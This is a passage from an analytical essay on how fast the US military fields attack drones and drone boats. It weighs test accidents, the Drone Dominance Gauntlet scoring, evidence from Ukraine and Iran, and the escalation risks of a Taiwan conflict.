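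The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* attributes the acceleration to a command sent by mistake, though the Navy has not confirmed this. If this is right, a person made the first error, but the boat then executed a command to move while under tow. People will sometimes send the wrong command, and a boat that failed safely would have ignored this one or required confirmation.

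In July, a Corsair made by BlackSea's rival Saronic stopped unexpectedly during another test. Officials were still working on what Reuters calls a software glitch when a BlackSea boat hit the Corsair's starboard side at speed, rode up over its deck and landed back in the water. It is less clear why the BlackSea boat didn't stop. Its sensors may have missed the Corsair, its software may have handled a stationary boat badly, or the people in charge may have failed to halt it.

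A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such breakdowns can go undetected when each company tests its own product. The DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stands behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon has not explained the pause, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris was at fault. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

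Supporters of fast fielding can fairly reply that tests are meant to expose such faults. Nobody died, and it is much better for the boats to collide off California than in the Taiwan Strait. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats can and cannot do.

The timing, however, supports the critics. The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. In April the Navy office that buys the boats had praised a demonstration of their control software as "a major step forward". If the account of the causes is correct, a similar breakdown occurred twice within weeks, which suggests the Navy carried on before it had fixed the first one. The tests found faults, but only after the Navy had begun buying in quantity. The June accident also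 complicates Wallin's point about safety rules, because an uncrewed boat can still endanger the people who handle it.

Outsiders know about these events mainly because people talked to reporters. *Incident 1561* (2026), the AI Incident Database's public record of the June accident, is based on one press report and was added a year after the accident. The Senate's proposed incident repository would give investigators a better record.

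### How a Gauntlet scores drones

The Drone Dominance Program tests drones as part of its purchasing process. It plans to spend $1.1 billion over two years on more than 200,000 small attack drones and picks the suppliers through four main competitions called Gauntlets.

Gauntlet I began at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that military personnel flew drones from 26 manufacturers after two hours of training. They had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, then hunt for targets in an urban area. Each team used up ten drones. Evaluators measured accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. The operators also rated the drones, and Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that the main question was whether they would take the drone to battle.

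The overall score combined these results with an assessment of each company's manufacturing capacity. Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, won with 99.3 points for a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Neros, a Californian start-up, came second with 87.5, and nine other winners scored between 70 and about 80. Six companies did well in the missions but were not among the overall winners. Counting manufacturing capacity makes sense for a buyer who needs thousands of drones quickly, but the ranking therefore doesn't measure only how well the drones fly.

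The first competition was also fairly undemanding. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that it did not test resistance to jamming or performance at night, though Autonomy Global describes night flights in the urban missions. The DIU later disclosed that only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometres. By then the Pentagon had ordered about 30,000 drones from the winners.

Gauntlet II was harder. First, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying round in Michigan. Those that advanced had to deliver 120 attack drones with no Chinese batteries or motors at least two weeks before the main event, or face disqualification. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* describes plans for continuous jamming, moving targets, night missions and four days of training. The main event took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer.

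In *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, Harper (2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies. All 11 models in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres. This is a clear improvement, but it is not directly comparable with the earlier 24 percent, because a model that reaches 15 kilometres on one flight can fall short on the next.

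The number of flights also limits what testers can conclude about reliability. The 1,858 sorties average about 81 per model. Even if a model flew 81 sorties without a failure, testers could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 3.6 percent. A rate near that limit could still mean more than 2,000 failures among 60,000 drones.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, puts the orders at 14,000 from Neros, which won the close-quarters category and came third in long-range strike, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which won long-range strike. But the DIU's deputy director, Travis Metz, had already announced the 60,000 total in June, during the qualifying round, according to *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, published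 by the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The competition decided which companies would get the orders, but it was not set up to decide whether any of the drones was ready to buy in such numbers.

### What a Gauntlet leaves out

A Gauntlet resembles operational testing in some important ways. Ordinary troops fly the drones, and in Gauntlet II troops also wrote the scenarios. The military gets the results within weeks, and losing companies can improve their designs and try again six months later. A conventional programme rarely gives troops so many rival designs to compare.

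Operational testing, however, is supposed to establish whether a weapon works well enough for its mission. A ranking cannot do that, because the best drone in a weak field still comes first. Testing should also show how a drone performs after months in storage, when tired troops operate it, and against an enemy who changes tactics. Even the jamming used in the tests is limited. Leo Burkardt, an Army officer who speaks for the programme on testing, told an industry audience that test ranges face tight restrictions on the signals they can transmit. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that aviation and communications regulators are slow to grant clearance and that no quick solution is in sight.

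Safety checks are separate from the competition. Companies that supply warheads must go through a joint weapons review, and the Drone Dominance Program warns them that its help does not guarantee approval. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the page where the programme posts its contract documents, includes a software safety programme for armed drones. A contractor also checks the drones for cyber weaknesses and suspect parts. The Pentagon is therefore not skipping safety. However, the public can see the leaderboard but not the safety results, so nobody outside can tell whether a high-scoring drone also fails safely.

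The scoring may also make later testing harder. Gauntlet II gave an advantage to drones that recognise targets automatically or search an area with little help from the operator. Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target the operator selected, which would make it a semi-autonomous weapon. If future winners also choose their own targets, they will need senior review and much more evidence than 81 flights.

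### Learning by failing

Burkardt said the programme accepted these gaps because battlefield feedback changes what a drone needs to do about every 45 days, so a company that spends a year perfecting a design will deliver something obsolete. Like David Berger, he was content to start with a "60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. Skycutter makes a related argument in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), calling many of its rivals' drones "overengineered". It also says that its partner SkyFall makes about 123,000 drones a month, which would give SkyFall far more chances to find and correct mistakes than any test programme could.

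A 2025 trial in Alaska shows how failure can be useful. The DIU invited four companies to fly long-range attack drones under jamming for its Artemis project. One drone missed its target and hit a hill, and another overshot and burned, according to DroneXL's *US drones stumble in Alaska* (2025). Trent Emeneker, a DIU official, admitted that the results were "not what I would have hoped for" but thought it too early to write off the project. In Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025), he said that the United States was "really far behind" and had to catch up. Advocates of speed and advocates of testing should both want more trials like this, because the drones failed on a range, under relevant conditions, before the Pentagon had bought them in bulk.

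Learning by failing also requires people to agree on what happened. During a large Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in 2026, Anduril said that its Bolt-M drone was connected to the Army's new command network. The soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) said either that the drones they tested were not connected or that they did not know. Anduril may have been right, since a soldier flying a drone might not see the connection. But a company's account of its own product needs an independent check, such as a network log.

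The companies and their investors also make money from early orders, while troops and bystanders bear much of the risk if a drone is unsafe. Neros has won roughly $100 million in orders through the programme, and investors including Andreessen Horowitz valued Saronic at $4 billion before it had announced a major contract. This financial interest is a reason to give more weight to test data than to press releases, though it does not make the companies' argument wrong.

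Pentagon testers also have doubts about the method. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that a "fail fast" culture can produce fragile solutions that fail in dangerous ways, and criticises the habit of fixing safety faults only after they occur. The guidebook also describes a system that might save lives in an imminent operation. Commanders want it, but testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already misbehaved several times. The guidebook leaves open whether a commander could ethically use it.

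In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Those general-purpose models are very different from the narrower software that guides a small attack drone, so the refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's view of its own models than of whether the Gauntlet drones are safe.

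## What Ukraine shows and what a war over Taiwan would risk

The case for fielding drones quickly draws heavily on the war in Ukraine. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, are among the most common weapons there. When Russian troops jam the radio link, the pilot loses control. The drone's maker can then switch frequencies, connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, or add software that finishes the attack without a link, and the Russians start looking for a way to defeat the new version. In *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024*, Watling and Reynolds (2025) describe both armies adapting in this way to gain an advantage. Advocates of fielding drones quickly therefore fear that a drone would be obsolete by the time a long test programme certified it.

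The American GMLRS guided rocket shows how quickly test results can go out of date. Ukraine's armed forces told researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, that nearly 70 percent of their GMLRS rockets hit in 2022. The share fell to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Because Russian air defences had adapted, an accurate test report from 2022 could have misled a commander three years later. But the rockets inflicted heavy losses before the Russians adapted, so it mattered that they worked at the start.

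### Production, losses and hits

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At its current rate, Ukraine makes as many drones in about a week as the Drone Dominance Program plans to buy in two years. In Ukraine, too, orders are growing faster than deliveries. By October, its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, while deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

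Ukrainian officials said that drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025, 80 percent of all targets hit (Osborne, *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*). They claimed that drones hit another 800,000 in less than half of 2026 and caused more than 90 percent of Russian losses (RBC-Ukraine, *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей*, 2026). In September the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). The three percentages measure slightly different things and come from a government at war, but together they leave little doubt that drones now do most of the killing.

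Ukraine's drones hit targets wastefully. If Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and hits targets at the pace of early 2026, it makes about six drones for each target it hits. This ratio gives an idea of the scale but isn't a hit rate, because some of the drones are scouts and others are still in storage. Russia's losses are also enormous. The total in *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August* (Vivdych, 2026) works out to more than 770 a day.

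Long-range drones do worse against good defences. RUSI's researchers found that only about 10 percent reach their targets, and that Ukraine often has to send more than 100 along a single route to exhaust the air defences before a cruise missile or a larger drone can destroy the target. Drones with a low hit rate can still be useful. Plichta, in the *RUSI Journal*, studied Ukraine's one-way drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did Russia severe harm, although air defences could shoot the drones down.

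### Another reading of the same war

Stacie Pettyjohn drew a more cautious lesson in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). People still piloted most drones on both sides, few drones shared a network, and their small size kept their effects local. Neither army had gained a decisive edge, because each kept responding to the other's innovations. CNAS's companion study, *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), adds that Ukraine usually innovated first but Russia adapted quickly and expanded production in a way Ukraine could not match. Drones did the most damage when they found targets that artillery then fired on within minutes.

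Parts of that picture are now out of date. By late 2025 Ukraine was fielding some drones that could recognise targets and coordinate strikes, according to *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) by the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv. Drones have also taken over much of the work that artillery did in 2023. But Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that drones are "not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". He thinks armies increasingly need drones to get their expensive weapons through to the target. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on an FPV team in the Donbas, gives a sceptical account in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*.

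For the American debate, Ukraine's millions of FPV flights are good evidence that an army can field cheap, piloted drones before perfecting them. A pilot can often compensate for a badly built drone, and can turn away if a child appears on the screen. The flights are much weaker evidence about drones that search for their own targets, because pilots did the part that is hardest to test.

Ukraine did test its drones. Both sides had spent years trying out small military drones in the field before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, as the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* points out. Since then, the front has served as a continuous operational test, where a manufacturer can learn within days that its drone no longer works.

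Combat is a poor test of safety, though. A unit under fire will notice that a drone missed a tank, but it may never learn that the drone flew on and hit a farmhouse. Ukrainians also accept risks because the alternative is occupation. The United States can still test in peacetime, and if war came, it could waive the senior review on grounds of urgent military need.

### American drones in the war with Iran

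The United States got its own combat evidence on 28 February 2026, when American forces fired LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, at the start of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes the drone, which is a copy of the Iranian Shahed. It costs $55,000 or less and has a reported range of 500 miles, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut*. The price is close to the goal Aditi Kumar had described for such drones.

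The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* calls the Iran war "clear evidence" that the era of precise mass has arrived. Iran's side of the war supports that claim better than America's does. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that the stock of LUCAS drones was "in the dozens" and that the military had "shipped what we had". Using a few dozen drones can show that a design works, but it can't show what effect thousands would have.

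The results are also mostly secret. Michael said that the drones "work very well so far" but would not discuss their targets. TWZ's *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As Indispensable By U.S. Admiral* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, also praised them, and that his forces kept using them after the first strikes. Army Recognition's *U.S. Conducts First Combat Use of LUCAS Kamikaze Drone* notes that US Central Command had not disclosed how many it fired or how many reached their targets. The targets were mainly fixed sites such as command posts, air defences and missile launchers. A drone can fly to a fixed site by following coordinates that a person chose beforehand, which requires fairly little autonomy. The Washington Times (2026) treated the role of AI in the fighting as an open question.

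In July three drone boats struck an Iranian submarine and ship maintenance facility. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) describes the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat. The boats were Saronic Corsairs, the model that had stopped dead during a test off California a year earlier. Advocates of speed can reasonably claim this quick move from failed test to combat as a success. But the target was a fixed port, so the strike provides little evidence of whether the Corsair can now avoid other boats in crowded water.

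CENTCOM (2026) announced in August that it would build a multinational task force around attack drones. The military evidently trusts these drones, and it has seen data the public hasn't.

### From the Donbas to the Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, said in June 2024 that he intended "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones, he said, would make the Chinese forces "utterly miserable" and buy time for other American forces to arrive. He aims to deny China control of the air and sea around Taiwan, even if the United States does not gain control itself. In December 2025 he said that cheap drones had made attacking more costly and so favoured defenders, according to Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'*.

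Ukraine's drones would mostly be useless in a war over Taiwan. The Strait is about 170 kilometres wide, and the best models in Gauntlet II flew 15. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) points out that American forces would need longer-range drones unless the forces were stationed on Taiwan, and that such drones would cost more, so there would be fewer of them. LUCAS could reach the Strait from Japan's south-western islands or the northern Philippines, but not from Guam. The plan therefore depends on allied governments, and Senator Gallego feared that one misdirected drone could destroy their trust. CNAS suggested in 2024 that Washington consider storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, but warned that it would have to weigh the military benefit against the geopolitical risk.

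Geography favors China in a drone war over Taiwan. For *Swarms over the Strait*, CNAS researchers compiled data on military drone transfers from 1995 to 2023, studied three recent wars, and ran a tabletop exercise in which players talked through how each side might use drones around Taiwan. They concluded that Chinese forces were better placed to use drones than either the United States or Taiwan. Pettyjohn told Keller (2024), in *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone 'Hellscape' to Defend Taiwan*, that China has many small drones it can launch from its mainland. The CNAS finding predates LUCAS, but a few dozen American drones would not reverse it.

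The targets would also be different. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* that the US Army is working on plans to fire LUCAS at enemy warships. If a drone flies 600 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour, a ship moving at 25 kilometres an hour could be more than 80 kilometres from its original position when the drone arrives. Either someone has to send the drone updates through heavy jamming, or the drone has to search for the ship itself. Searching would make it an autonomous weapon, so this use would need much more evidence than the strikes on Iran, even though it looks like a small extension of them.

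Pettyjohn and Campbell propose that Taiwan counter jamming with simple weapons that attack any ship they meet inside a set area. These defences would start 80 kilometres from the coast and grow denser towards the beaches. Once an invasion fleet is at sea, few innocent ships would be in the area, which makes the plan easier to justify. It would still be risky near the edges of the area, and China intends to use requisitioned civilian ships to carry troops and supplies.

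Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles might damage about ten ships. They assume the drones are fairly unreliable, so the drones by themselves would hit only two or three. At LUCAS prices, the drones would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million for each ship they hit, which is very cheap if the ship is carrying troops. China has more than 140 major surface warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids.

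Reliability matters more in these raids than the large number of drones might suggest. Suppose a group of ships can shoot down 80 drones before its interceptors run out. If an attacker launches 100 drones and all of them arrive, 20 get through. If ten crash on the way, only ten get through, so a 10 percent failure rate halves the number of hits.

Taiwan also lacks the long front on which Ukraine has had more than four years to correct its drones. An invasion would probably begin with attacks on satellites, networks and launchers, which would make it hard to collect data or send out new software. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. Its ships would therefore have to cross repeatedly, and hitting a ship on the first crossing would matter more than hitting it later. This supports arguments both for fielding drones early and for testing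 them first, because drones that arrive after the first week may be too late, and so may the discovery that they don't work in rough seas. If the war dragged on, as CNAS thought likely in 2024, the ability to build and redesign drones quickly would regain much of its value.

Paparo's forces are trying to learn beforehand, but they hold their live exercises outside the western Pacific, away from foreign observers. This is sensible, because CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) reports that Chinese military researchers search American defence publications for weaknesses in US drones. But the drones may not operate in the Strait's weather and waves until they have to fight there. The Marine Corps has avoided copying Ukraine too closely. It chose two attack drones that cost much more than ordinary FPVs, and Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the choice makes sense given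 where the Marines expect to fight and how they would supply the drones.

### How an accident could spread

Suppose Chinese warships are exercising close to Taiwan and the US Navy has sent armed drone boats to watch them. One boat mistakes a Chinese coastguard cutter for a target, or obeys a command sent in error, as apparently happened off California in 2025. It rams the cutter, explodes and kills several of the crew.

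The Chinese commander would have to decide quickly whether more attacks were coming. Armed drones usually arrive in large numbers, so this one could be the first of hundreds, and the commander could lose a ship while waiting for an explanation. Both sides would also have reasons to fire first. Crowded troop ships and drone launchers whose position the enemy already knows are easy targets, and an officer who expects to lose them may prefer to use them first. Washington would presumably say the boat had malfunctioned, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same, and American officers could need hours to find out what had happened.

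Any of these steps might not happen. Chinese leaders might decide that one cutter was not worth a war with a nuclear power, or accept an apology. Small, mobile launchers are hard to find, so an army that relies on them may feel less pressure to shoot first than one that relies on a few large airfields. The scenario rests on reasoning rather than on evidence from past crises. Realistic trials would make the scenario's first mistake less likely, and the targeting records that the Senate committee wants could help show that nobody ordered the attack, if Washington shared them and Beijing believed them.

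Delay is also dangerous. Xi Jinping has told China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, although Pettyjohn and Campbell treat 2027 as an internal benchmark, not a decision to attack. They argue that China may never invade if the expected losses and risks stay high enough. If a large stock of drones would help persuade Beijing that they are too high, fielding it two years late could contribute to a war that kills tens of thousands of people. Even a small reduction in the chance of such a war might justify a somewhat larger chance of an accident.

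This argument is convincing as a case for buying drones, but less so as a case for sending them on patrol. Attack drones stored in the Philippines can deter an invasion and can't attack anyone by mistake until somebody launches them, while an armed boat that shadows Chinese ships every day could make such a mistake at any time. The argument also holds only if Beijing thinks the drones work, and Chinese researchers are looking for signs that they don't.

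### What the war games tested

Some evidence suggests that drones make crises safer. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, argues that leaders feel less need to retaliate when they lose a drone than when they lose a pilot, an effect he calls "remote-controlled restraint." He tested this in an experiment, described in War on the Rocks, in which groups of military officers played nearly identical war games at the same time. In every game, an adversary shot down one of their side's aircraft. He told some groups that the aircraft was a drone and the others that it had a crew, so any consistent difference between their responses should come from that detail.

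In the game, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg. Officers in a game do not face real deaths or an angry public, so the gap might be smaller in a real crisis. The result is still good evidence that governments can lose cheap drones without being drawn into a war, which is one attraction of attritable systems.

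In the games, the side that lost a drone chose not to retaliate because nobody on its side had died. If a drone attacks by mistake, the other side has to decide whether to retaliate, and it may have dead sailors. Its position is closer to that of the teams that lost a crewed aircraft, all of which retaliated, although those teams were responding to a deliberate act. Leaders might be more forgiving if they believed the attack was an accident, or angrier if they thought a machine had chosen to kill their sailors. Researchers could test this with Lin-Greenberg's method by telling one group of officers that a crewed ship had fired on theirs by mistake and another group that an autonomous boat had.

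He also warns that because drones lower the stakes of a confrontation, leaders may start more of them, even if each one is milder. He describes drones as adding "new rungs on the escalation ladder" in the book discussed in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program. More confrontations mean more chances for a malfunction. If an armed boat had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unintended attack on each patrol, 10,000 patrols would carry a 63 percent chance of at least one. The Navy would need about 30,000 trials without an unintended attack to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 10,000.
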